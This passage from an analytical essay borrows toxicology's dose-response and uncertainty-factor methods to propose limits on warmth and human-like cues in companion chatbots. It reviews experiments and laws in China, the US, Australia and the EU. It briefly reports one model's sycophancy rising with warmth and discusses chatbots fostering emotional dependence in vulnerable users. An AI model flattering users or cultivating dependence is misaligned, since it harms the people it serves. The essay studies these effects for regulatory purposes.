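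Nobody has set a limit for any single cue yet, so the index can't be calculated. But researchers have tested in experiments whether the cues' effects add up.

### What people notice in ten countries

The largest of these experiments began with a survey. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious.

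The team also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of warmth. These percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the answers and the two researchers who checked its work often disagreed. Still, a list of cues drawn up by experts could easily leave out the ones users notice most. AnthroBench's fourteen behaviours, for example, don't include response speed.

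Ratings of human-likeness averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

### Two packages of cues in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then ran a factorial experiment, in which each participant is randomly assigned one of the possible combinations of cues. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries and grouped the cues into two packages. The design package gave the chatbot a human name, a human emoji as its portrait, informal language and uneven response times. The sociability package made it warm and empathetic, and had it ask follow-up questions and adapt its manner to the user. A quarter of the participants got neither package, a quarter got both, and the rest got one or the other.

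| Package | Rise in human-likeness (1-to-5 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | 0.204 | 0.070 to 0.339 |
| Sociability only | 0.181 | 0.045 to 0.317 |
| Both | 0.386 | 0.251 to 0.522 |

The separate effects sum to 0.385, and the interaction, which is the joint effect minus that sum, is about 0.001. The match is this close partly by luck, because each of the four groups has its own sampling error. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the interaction a 95% range of −0.19 to 0.19. So even with 2,400 people, the packages could strengthen or weaken each other by about as much as either one adds alone.

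The results were different for outcomes other than human-likeness, which isn't itself a harm. Participants could entrust up to 100 points, worth real money, to the chatbot. They entrusted practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least, and the team could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. But they sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like version.

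The averages also hid differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own report, more trusting. In Japan, the design package alone lowered all three measures. The researchers treat these results as exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Toxicologists see similar variation between species. *A Comparative Multi-Bioassay Assessment of Tetracycline Mixture Toxicity in Water and Soil* reports that one mixture of two antibiotics seemed more toxic than predicted to a bacterium but less toxic than predicted to water fleas and brine shrimp. A rule for combining cues that works in Brazil may therefore fail in Japan.

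### Names, emojis, faces and competence

Smaller experiments have varied the cues separately. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot that began to make mistakes after the twelfth picture and later blamed its dusty, overheated workplace. The chatbot was called either "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", expressed much or little emotion, and did or didn't use emojis. About 30 people used each of the eight versions. The plainest version scored 1.98 out of 7 on questions about whether it had a mind, desires and emotions. Changing only the name to "Jamie" raised this score by 0.99, adding only emojis raised it by 0.69, and expressing more emotion alone raised it by 1.66.

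| Cues together | Sum of separate gains | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Name and emojis | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| Name and emotion | 2.65 | 2.19 |
| Emotion and emojis | 2.35 | 2.51 |
| All three | 3.34 | 2.27 |

All three cues together produced only about two thirds of the predicted gain. Calling a chatbot Jamie may add little if it already expresses sorrow. The groups were so small, though, that the shortfall could just about be due to chance.

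The researchers also scored how much participants comforted the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 9, and analysed the logarithms of the scores. On the log scale, the three cues together raised comforting by 0.40, slightly less than the 0.43 expected from adding their separate effects. Converted back to the original scale, the typical score rose by 2.6 points, more than the expected 2.0. The same data therefore suggest slight antagonism on one scale and synergy on the other. Warmth ratings have no natural scale, so researchers would need to choose one before looking for synergy.

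Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested an investment-advice chatbot on 1,256 people. Versions of the chatbot had either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, were called either "David" or a bot number, and wrote either like a person or like a machine. Averaged over the other cues, human-like writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points out of 7 and the photo by 0.20, while the name added almost nothing. Adding both the photo and the name to machine-like text did not raise perceived human-likeness, as that version scored 0.08 points below the fully machine-like one. None of the cues, alone or combined, significantly changed trust.

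Chatbot users encounter competence together with warmth, although competence is not itself an anthropomorphic cue. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) set both at three levels and had 58 people, mostly students, try all nine combinations. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mainly increased trust. The researchers found no significant interaction for either outcome. Another 57 people tried combinations of two kinds of empathy, understanding a feeling and sharing it, again with no significant interaction for human-likeness or trust. The researchers write in their discussion that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their interaction test for human-likeness doesn't support this (p = 0.154).

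Clear interactions do sometimes appear. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes to a chatbot that raised money for a wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and argued from emotion or from facts. People considered it least risky when it was optimistic and factual, and most risky when it was pessimistic and factual. The effect of a factual style therefore depended on whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic. The researchers found no such interaction for the amount people donated.

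### Adding effects is not adding doses

Even if the effects in these experiments had added up exactly, that would not establish dose addition. Adding average effects gives the same answer as adding doses only when the dose-response curve is a straight line. In the threshold example above, the separate effects are both zero and so sum to zero, but dose addition predicts harm.

Adding effects leads to the opposite error when a curve flattens. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, moving from minimal to medium warmth raised human-likeness by 1.02 points, and moving from minimal to maximal raised it by 1.31. Suppose for illustration that the maximal setting is twice the medium dose. Adding two medium effects then predicts a rise of 2.04 instead of 1.31. A researcher who added effects would report this shortfall as antagonism, even though both doses are of the same cue.

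To test dose addition, researchers would first need a dose-response curve for each cue to find equally effective doses. They would then give some people half the effective dose of each of two cues and check whether the effect matched that of a full dose of either cue alone. Most of the experiments here used only two levels, "on" and "off", so their results can't be used to draw these curves or test dose addition.

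### A match that arithmetic guarantees

The dependency pattern in Kirk and colleagues' steering trial at first seems to offer better evidence because it is closer to a harm. The added risk was one in 23 each for warmth and emotional topics, and one in 11 for both together. The sum of the separate risks (1/23 + 1/23 = 0.087) is close to the joint risk (1/11 = 0.091).

This close match says almost nothing about whether warmth and emotional talk add up. The first one in 23 is an average over people with both kinds of topic, and the second is an average over people with warm and cold chatbots. Suppose the true shares with the pattern were these:

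| | Political topics | Emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Cold chatbot | 18% | 18% |
| Warm chatbot | 18% | 27% |

Here warmth and emotional talk cause harm only in combination. Yet the average share rises by 4.5 points, from 18% with cold chatbots to 22.5% with warm ones, and the difference between topics is also 4.5 points. The two differences add up to 9 points, which is the gap between the people who had both warmth and emotional talk and the people who had neither. When the groups are of equal size, the two differences always add up to this gap, whatever the four percentages are.

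A proper test would compare the four groups directly, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did with theirs. The published risks are rounded too coarsely to reconstruct the four percentages, but anyone could calculate them from the trial's public data. If most of the harm comes from the combination, a limit on warmth would matter mainly for products that invite people to talk about their troubles.

### Why interactions are hard to detect

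With the same number of participants, the estimate of an interaction in a two-by-two experiment is twice as uncertain as the estimate of a simple difference between two groups. Researchers therefore need four times as many participants to detect an interaction as large as that difference, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

Detecting an effect as large as the one behind the methylmercury value takes about 240 people in total. Detecting an equally large interaction takes nearly 1,000, and detecting one half as large takes nearly 4,000. For an effect the size of EFSA's one IQ point, the total rises from about 7,000 to about 28,000 for an interaction of the same size. None of the factorial experiments on chatbot cues had close to that many participants. A finding of "no significant interaction" in a study of 244 or 360 people therefore gives little assurance that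 cues don't reinforce each other, especially as these experiments lasted a single session and didn't measure lasting loneliness or failed attempts to cut down.

### Cues that rise together

Changing one cue at a time is also hard. Before their main experiment, Genç and colleagues asked 193 people to identify the chatbot's manner. When the submissive chatbot was pessimistic, about 60% recognised it as submissive, but fewer than 25% did when it was optimistic, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. When Kadambi and colleagues raised competence from minimal to medium, perceived warmth also rose by 1.1 points out of 7.

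Training also seems to link cues, since sycophancy rose with warmth in Kirk and colleagues' model. A company that makes its next model a little friendlier may therefore increase several cues at once without intending to.

Companies can still suppress a particular cue, at least if it is easy to describe. They can tell a chatbot not to say "I feel", for example, but the rest of its manner may not change. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to claim a body, emotions or humanity, but still made some versions warm and sociable.

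### One limit for the whole bundle?

A regulator could set a limit for each cue and combine the limits with a hazard index, or set one limit for the whole set of cues. Toxicologists face the same choice between assessing a mixture's components and assessing the mixture as if it were a single chemical.

With a separate limit for each cue, a company would know exactly what to change, and testers could count the messages that contain the cue, which gives a scale with a true zero. But each cue would need its own dose-response curve, so AnthroBench's fourteen behaviours would need fourteen curves, and any of their 91 pairs might interact. Companies could also replace a limited cue with one that has no limit, such as a human-like delay before an affectionate reply.

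Setting a limit on the whole bundle of cues requires only one dose-response curve, which already includes any synergy between them. Kirk and colleagues tested a bundle in this way, because their vector changed a whole manner at once. But the result applies only to bundles with a similar composition. According to More and colleagues, three European Commission committees generally advised against treating mixtures as single chemicals, because the method works only when the composition doesn't vary. The mix of cues in chatbots varies a great deal between companies and from one user to the next.

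Toxicologists sometimes estimate how much of a mixture is present by measuring one typical ingredient, called a marker substance. A regulator could similarly estimate how human-like a model's behaviour is by counting how often it claims to have feelings, but a company could remove those claims and leave the rest of the model's behaviour just as warm.

Perceived human-likeness is another candidate for a single measure. Reani and colleagues argue that it applies to new products better than any particular combination of cues, and they call it the effective dose a person experiences. In their data, people who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more. Yet the cues that raised human-likeness didn't significantly raise trust, either in their experiment or in the six-country one. People inclined to trust chatbots may simply be inclined to see them as human too. A limit on perceived human-likeness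 could therefore make chatbots seem less human without preventing the harm.

Counting the messages at least as warm as a reference reply seems the better way to measure cues that act together, because a judge can consider all the cues in a message. Separate limits would still make sense for cues that can do harm on their own. For example, a chatbot's claim to have had a childhood could mislead people even if the chatbot otherwise shows little warmth.

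Researchers could check whether one limit is fair to different products without testing all 91 pairs. They could build two chatbots that send the same number of very warm messages. One would express warmth mainly through pet names and declarations of affection, and the other through sympathy and shared stories. The researchers would then randomly assign people to use one or the other for several months. If both chatbots produced about the same amount of loneliness or failed attempts to cut down, at more than one dose, a regulator could treat them as dilutions of the same thing. If one did much more harm, the two would need different limits despite having the same score.

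## Uncertainty factors and vulnerable people

Researchers mostly test chatbots on adult volunteers, while regulators worry most about people such as a lonely fifteen-year-old or someone having a breakdown. Toxicologists handle such gaps by dividing the dose from a study by an uncertainty factor. The sixth premise is that such a factor can also cover chatbot users who are more sensitive than the people in the trials.

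### Where the factor of 100 comes from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh recommended dividing the highest dose that had no effect in animals by 100. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* explains the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by a factor of ten for differences between people. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which sets out EFSA's current practice, adds that toxicologists arrived at this interpretation later.

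Each tenfold uncertainty factor has one part for uptake (how much of the chemical reaches the relevant organ and how long it stays there) and one for sensitivity (how strongly the body then reacts).

| Difference | Uptake | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Between people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Assessors replace any of these parts when they have data on the chemical itself. *Derivation of Human Toxicokinetic Parameters and Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factor of Citrinin* used a human trial of citrinin, a toxin from moulds, to replace the 3.16 for uptake with a factor calculated from how much people's blood levels varied. If assessors measure the amount in the blood directly, they can leave out the uptake part.

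The default factors of ten are less cautious than they look. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick examined data on a few drugs and sweeteners and judged the factors adequate but not worst-case. Bennekou and colleagues want an international group of experts to re-examine the combined factor of 100.

Chatbot trials study people, so assessors don't need the factor of ten for differences between animals and people. EFSA's default for human data keeps the factor of ten for differences among people. Assessors may use a smaller factor if the studies covered many kinds of people or if the endpoint is only an early sign of harm, as separation distress might be. They may add a further factor if the effect is severe and the dose-response curve is steep.

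### Calculating a factor from how much people vary

Assessors can also calculate the factor from the spread of people's tolerances, where a tolerance is the dose at which a person first shows the chosen effect. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, assume that tolerances are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) describes the spread. With a GSD of 2.5, about two thirds of people have a tolerance between the median divided by 2.5 and the median multiplied by 2.5. The factor is then

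factor = GSD^z

The value of z depends on the share of people the assessor is willing to leave unprotected. It is 2.326 for 1% and 1.645 for 5%. Suppose the median chatbot user can tolerate 20 very warm messages a day and the GSD is 2.5. Protecting all but 1% of people requires a factor of 8.4, which gives a limit of 2.4 messages a day, while protecting all but 5% requires a factor of 4.5, which gives a limit of 4.4.

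| GSD | Factor for all but 5% | Factor for all but 1% | Unprotected by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 25 | 5% |

The first row describes a typical chemical in the data that Chiu and Slob used. For a chemical that nobody has studied in this way, their figures imply that the factor for protecting all but 1% of people could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 40, because chemicals differ so much. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* applied this kind of analysis to the mental performance of workers exposed to the solvent PCE, although the data were too limited for a full dose-response curve.

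The spread of people's tolerances for human-like behaviour in chatbots is unknown, and the geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 2.5 is only an assumption. A regulator who divided by ten would be using a number from research on how bodies handle chemicals, which could easily be too small or too large for feelings about a chatbot.

The right factor also depends on the starting point. The calculation above starts from the median tolerance, but a benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk is the dose that a tenth of participants can't tolerate. With a GSD of 2.5, dividing that dose by only 2.6 reduces the share from 10% to 1%. If the trial's participants had been representative of users, dividing its benchmark dose by ten would leave fewer than one person in 10,000 unprotected.

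A trial may not include a representative sample, though. *Modeling the Human Kinetic Adjustment Factor for Inhaled Volatile Organic Chemicals* describes two interpretations of the tenfold factor for differences between people. The factor may compensate for a study that included too few members of a distinct sensitive group, or for a sample too small to reveal the lowest tolerances in a single population.

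Suppose 5% of users are very lonely and have a median tolerance of 5 very warm messages a day, with a geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 2, while everyone else has a median of 20 and a GSD of 2.5. Dividing 20 by an uncertainty factor of ten gives a guidance value of two messages a day, which leaves 9% of the lonely users and 0.6% of the others unprotected.

### Longer use, younger users and newer models

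Even human data leave gaps. Perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel, reduces the thyroid's uptake of iodine. In a study published by Greer and colleagues in 2002, 37 adults took perchlorate for 14 days. The US National Academy of Sciences proposed dividing the lowest dose in the study by ten, and the EPA adopted the result. Gary Ginsberg and Deborah Rice objected that the study was short, that the volunteers were healthy adults and that the calculation included no extra allowance for breastfed newborns. Massachusetts later divided by 100 instead.

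Kirk and colleagues' trial has the same weaknesses, since it lasted four weeks and enrolled only adults. Toxicologists call a four-week animal study subacute, a 13-week one subchronic and a two-year one chronic. Bennekou and colleagues cite the European Chemicals Agency's default factors of 3 for extrapolating from subacute to subchronic, 2 from subchronic to chronic, and 6 from subacute to chronic.

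It would be a mistake to apply the duration factor of 6 to chatbots just because Kirk and colleagues' trial also lasted four weeks. Four weeks is about 4% of a two-year rat study but only 0.1% of an 80-year human life. EFSA also rules out duration factors for chemicals that accumulate in the body, and the effects of a chatbot may well accumulate. Chatbot researchers also have no set of trials comparable to the 2,200 rat studies of pesticides in which Zarn and O'Brien found that the NOAEL stayed much the same whether a study lasted two weeks or two years.

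Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users but reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts, but the worst affected users may have been the hardest to reach.

American pesticide law offers a precedent for protecting children. *104th Congress Public Law 170*, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, requires an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when a pesticide's effect has a threshold. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them. The extra margin accounts for possible harm before or after birth and for incomplete data. The concern about incomplete data applies strongly to chatbots, and a similar rule would give companies an incentive to pay for the missing studies of adolescents.

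In practice, the EPA usually finds that the extra margin is unnecessary. For the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, Naidenko (2020) reviewed 59 pesticide assessments in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*. Excluding one class of insecticides, the EPA had applied an extra factor in only 4 of 31 assessments of short-term exposure through food and 5 of 41 of long-term exposure. Some of those factors were 3 rather than 10. This doesn't prove neglect, because the EPA tells assessors in its guidance to consider whether the usual factors already protect children. But a chatbot regulator could face the same pressure to waive the factor.

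Toxicologists have no default uncertainty factor for a new version of a language model, because a chemical's structure is fixed. Researchers could estimate one by repeating a trial with several models. If the benchmark doses had a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, a factor of about 1.9 would cover all but 5% of models.

The product of these factors grows quickly. The invented six-month trial of loneliness, with 200 people in each group, gave a BMDL of 3.9 very warm messages a day. The last factor in the table below is a guess, and the others are defaults for chemicals.

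| Gap | Divide by | Very warm messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.9 a day |
| Between people | 10 | One every 2.6 days |
| Six months to years | 2 | One every 5 days |
| Adults to children | 10 | One every 51 days |
| One model to another | 2 | One every 103 days |

For a child who reads 200 messages a day, the limit in the last row is about one very warm message in 20,000, which is effectively a ban.

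Multiplying the factors probably gives a larger total than necessary, because it assumes that every gap is near its worst at once. Chiu and Slob instead describe each gap as a range of possible values and combine the ranges. Suppose two independent gaps each have a typical factor of 1 and a 5% chance of needing a factor above 10. A combined factor of about 26, rather than 100, would then have a 5% chance of being too small. But this method requires ranges that assessors don't yet know for chatbots.

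### More sensitive, or more exposed?

People can suffer a larger effect because they are more sensitive or because they receive a larger dose. A 12-kilogram toddler who drinks the same glass of water as a 70-kilogram adult gets nearly six times the dose per kilogram of any contaminant in it, even if the toddler is no more sensitive. Congress told the EPA to consider what children eat separately from how susceptible they are. If assessors confuse dose with sensitivity, they may count the same risk twice, first by assuming heavy use and then by applying a larger uncertainty factor.

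Much of the evidence about vulnerable chatbot users concerns exposure. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they were roughly twice as high for a 20-year-old as for a 60-year-old. This difference in use doesn't establish that the same conversation affects a 20-year-old more.

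*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 users in seven countries. Among more educated and better-paid people, those who trusted chatbots were more likely to use them for emotional support. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, use depended on practical benefits such as round-the-clock availability, and trust made no difference. This survey, too, covers who uses chatbots and why, but doesn't measure who is harmed.

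To show greater sensitivity, researchers have to give different people the same dose and compare the effects. The evidence of this kind is thin.

**Lonely and anxiously attached people.** In Fang and colleagues' month-long trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, but they might also have become lonelier without a chatbot. In the 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people who wanted social connection more reported larger effects on their dealings with others. This link appeared among chatbot users but not in the word-game group, which makes it somewhat better evidence of sensitivity. However, the effects were self-reported and not necessarily harmful.

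Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, depression and anxiety at the start, so anyone could use their public data to check whether warmth affected lonely participants more. The loneliest tenth would be about 200 people, with 80 using warm chatbots and 80 using cold ones. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier, the check could reliably detect a difference only if warmth raised separation distress by about 20 points in this group, compared with 6 in the others. It could not reliably detect a doubling of the effect to 12 points.

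**Adolescents.** The trial that supplies the dose-response curve had no participants under 18. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the greatest risk chatbots pose to minors is shaping what they expect from relationships before they can question it, and that this often leaves no sign in the conversation. The argument is plausible, but testing it would mean following young people for years.

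The evidence on people prone to psychosis or in crisis comes mostly from individual cases and online posts. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites an analysis by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They found emotional dependency, detachment from reality and grief when a company replaced a model. Such reports are a good reason to take severe harm seriously, but assessors can't calculate a factor from them without knowing how many similar people used the same chatbots without harm.

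Researchers could hardly justify assigning someone prone to psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything, but they can test the chatbot instead. The users in the CoMPASS test conversations have cut themselves off from other people and depend almost completely on the chatbot, and the test measures whether the chatbot encourages this isolation and dependence. The test may identify a dangerous product, but it can't measure how much more sensitive a vulnerable person is than other users.

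### Ratings, bad months and benefits

Assessors can't meaningfully divide a warmth rating by ten, and the steering multiplier λ has a similar problem because the result depends on which chatbot counts as zero. If they set the limit at a tenth of the earlier benchmark dose for a 5% rise in separation distress, the limit is a λ of 0.06 with the unsteered chatbot as zero, but −0.95 with the coldest one as zero. They can avoid this by counting very warm messages instead, since zero then means no such messages.

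A bounded scale can also hide how sensitive some people are. Someone who starts a trial at 95 out of 100 for loneliness can get only five points worse, so the loneliest people may appear the least affected. Chiu and Slob point out a related difficulty, that the same 5% fall in red blood cells may harm someone with anaemia but not a healthy person. A small rise in loneliness may likewise matter more to someone who is already desperate.

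Xu and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that vulnerability depends on the situation rather than on belonging to a fixed group. Someone who is fine in January may be vulnerable in March after a divorce or the loss of a job, and someone who is hard to mislead may still become attached quickly. Vulnerability arises from a combination of the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing and product features such as permanent memory.

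An uncertainty factor that protects all but 1% of people on any given day could fail to protect many more over time, because vulnerability can be temporary. If a random 1% of users were in crisis each month, about 45% would have at least one crisis within five years. The real figure would be lower, because crises tend to recur in the same people. Assessors could allow for this by measuring the same people's tolerance repeatedly, in good months and bad, and calculating the factor from that wider spread. Chemical limits also have to protect people who fall ill or become pregnant, so a factor can still be useful when vulnerability is temporary, though it is harder to estimate.

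Xu and colleagues also claim that the effect of a chatbot's empathy depends on how well it fits the situation, not on its amount. If that were entirely true, limiting the amount would not help. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the amount, attachment changed too, so the amount matters for at least that endpoint. Xu and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about delusions, because a chatbot can agree with a false belief in any tone.

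The people most likely to become dependent on a chatbot may also benefit most from its comfort, whereas a pesticide does not benefit the children most easily poisoned by it. CoMPASS cites a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and a survey by Maples and colleagues in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, and argues that the same system can intensify a user's existing emotional state, for better or worse.

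If that is right, a limit strict enough to protect one lonely person could take comfort away from another. But none of these studies shows that the comfort depends on very warm messages. A patient chatbot that is available at any hour might help just as much without claiming to have missed the user.

### Other ways to protect vulnerable users

An assessor can divide time instead of warmth. Minutes have a true zero, so an hour a day divided by ten is six minutes. How much this protects people depends on n in the formula Cⁿ × t, where C is intensity and t is time. If n is 1, cutting the time to a tenth protects as much as cutting the intensity to a tenth. If n is 3, it protects only slightly more than halving the intensity would. A strict time cap could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

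Regulators could set a separate limit for minors, since companies can try to establish a user's age in advance but can't foresee other sources of vulnerability, such as a future divorce. Xu and colleagues generally oppose sorting users into groups, but they accept that minors need a higher baseline of protection because the main risk to them may not show in conversation. Without a dose-response curve for adolescents, however, regulators would be dividing the adult limit by a conventional factor. A separate limit for minors would also give vulnerable adults no additional protection.

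Researchers could recruit lonely people, estimate the spread of their tolerances and set the limit at the 5th percentile. In the example above, that would be 1.6 very warm messages a day, compared with two using the uncertainty factor of ten. The numbers are close only because of the assumptions in the example. A real trial might find that lonely people tolerate half as much as others or a twentieth as much, and the limit would reflect the difference. The trial could be ethical if it enrolled people in stable health, gave nobody a chatbot warmer than those already on sale, and let a clinician withdraw anyone who got worse. The drawback is that a limit set for a minority would apply to everyone, unless people could opt out.

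Regulators could exclude vulnerable people from using chatbots, much as toxicologists sometimes exclude a group from a limit. EFSA's guidance values, for example, don't apply to infants under 16 weeks, for whom assessors follow separate guidance. But a list of people too vulnerable for chatbots would be hard to complete. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If each condition had its own rule and the strictest applied, people with the most reasons to want company would be the most restricted. People who are excluded may also turn to models that no regulator oversees.

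Of these, a percentile of the sensitive group is the best basis for a general limit, because it replaces a borrowed factor with a measurement. It can't cover people whom researchers can't safely enrol. For them, Xu and colleagues propose that a chatbot should adjust its behaviour in response to signs in the conversation, such as growing isolation or a request to confirm a suspicion, and return to normal when the signs pass. This requires software that can recognise those signs reliably. It also regulates what the chatbot says, whereas a numerical limit regulates only the amount of human-like behaviour. For example, a limit on very warm messages would not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user, in a neutral tone, that the neighbours are spies.

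## From a guidance value to an enforceable rule

To enforce the guidance value, a regulator has to turn it into a rule for companies, because it can't fine people for reading more very warm messages than the value allows. It then has to defend the rule in court and test products against it. The seventh premise is that regulators can make companies comply.

### From five messages a day to 5%

Suppose the guidance value is five very warm messages a day. The maximum share of very warm messages from a chatbot is then five divided by the number of messages the user reads each day.

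| Messages read a day | Largest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | 1% |

The regulator has to decide which user to protect before turning the guidance value into a product limit. Under a 5% limit, someone who reads 100 messages a day would get five very warm ones, which matches the guidance value. Someone who reads 500 would get 25, five times the guidance value. Someone who reads 20 would get only one, and would lose warmth that did no harm.

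Chemical regulators make similar decisions. The World Health Organization assumes a standard adult in its drinking-water guidelines and often allots only 20% of the acceptable intake to water, because people may also take in the substance from food or air. In the textbook example, the guidance value is 0.005 milligrams per kilogram a day, so a 70-kilogram adult can take in 0.35 milligrams a day. A fifth of that is 0.07 milligrams, so the limit for an adult who drinks two litres a day is 0.035 milligrams per litre. A regulator could make the same allowance for people who use several chatbots. If it allotted half of the five messages to each of two products, the limit for each would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

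Regulators set the limit for a pesticide residue in food at the amount that remains when farmers use the pesticide properly, then check that people's total intake stays below the guidance value. They could limit chatbot warmth in the same way, by finding out how warm a good chatbot needs to be, setting the limit there, and checking that heavy users' exposure stays within the guidance value. This would rule out warmth that serves no purpose, even if it is safe.

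A rule could also apply the guidance value to each user. The app would count very warm messages, and after the fifth it would answer more plainly until midnight. This would account for some people using the app more than others, but software would have to rate the warmth of every message before sending it. A companion that turned cool in the evening might also upset people more than one that had been mild all day, and users could reset the count by opening a second account.

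### What the laws limit now

China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are some of the most detailed rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are not covered unless they also provide such interaction.

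Companies may not pander to users excessively or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. Companies must also show users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and must prominently notify those who show signs of dependence that the replies come from an AI. The full text is available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

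The measures don't define "excessively". *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that they also give no figure for how often or how long people must interact before the interaction counts as "continuing". Someone absorbed in philosophy and someone who has become dependent may look much alike in the usage data. A figure could still come later. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) quotes an official at a national standards institute who says that supporting standards still need to be drawn up.

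New York's law has been in force since November 2025. It requires companies to tell users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, according to MoFo's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

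The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its "anthropomorphic features", but doesn't limit how many of them it may have. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and must remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A version that the California Assembly considered in July 2025 would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but the enacted law doesn't include this requirement.

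In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) of Fudan University compared these two laws with a draft of China's measures and concluded that the American approach lets the user decide the degree of intimacy and intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide.

Many other states have followed. JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Congress had passed none, although the House had approved a bill that includes break reminders for minors.

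The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in January, is the bill that comes closest to regulating the cues themselves. It would prohibit chatbots for minors from calling themselves "I" or "me", suggesting that they have human emotions, or using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. A chatbot that did any of these "at any point" would break the rule. Of the three replies to the rejected job applicant, only the cool one would pass. The warm one would fail because it says "I'm sorry", just as the very warm one would fail because it says "My heart sank".

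An Australian code regulates what chatbots can generate. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) explains that companies must assess the risk that their systems will produce restricted material, such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. High-risk systems need age checks, and medium-risk ones need either age checks or safeguards against such output. Penalties can reach 49.9 million Australian dollars. The code contains little about unhealthy relationships with a chatbot that never produces restricted material.

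Fraser and colleagues note that companion chatbots in the European Union are subject mainly to the AI Act's duty to disclose that they are AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but this ban doesn't include a scale either. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

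| Rule or bill | Numbers on use or behaviour | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 hours; ages 14 and 18 | Reminders; access |
| New York, in force | 3 hours | Reminders |
| California | 3 hours; age 18 | Reminders for minors |
| New York bill | 12 hours; age 18 | Memory of personal matters; access to named features |
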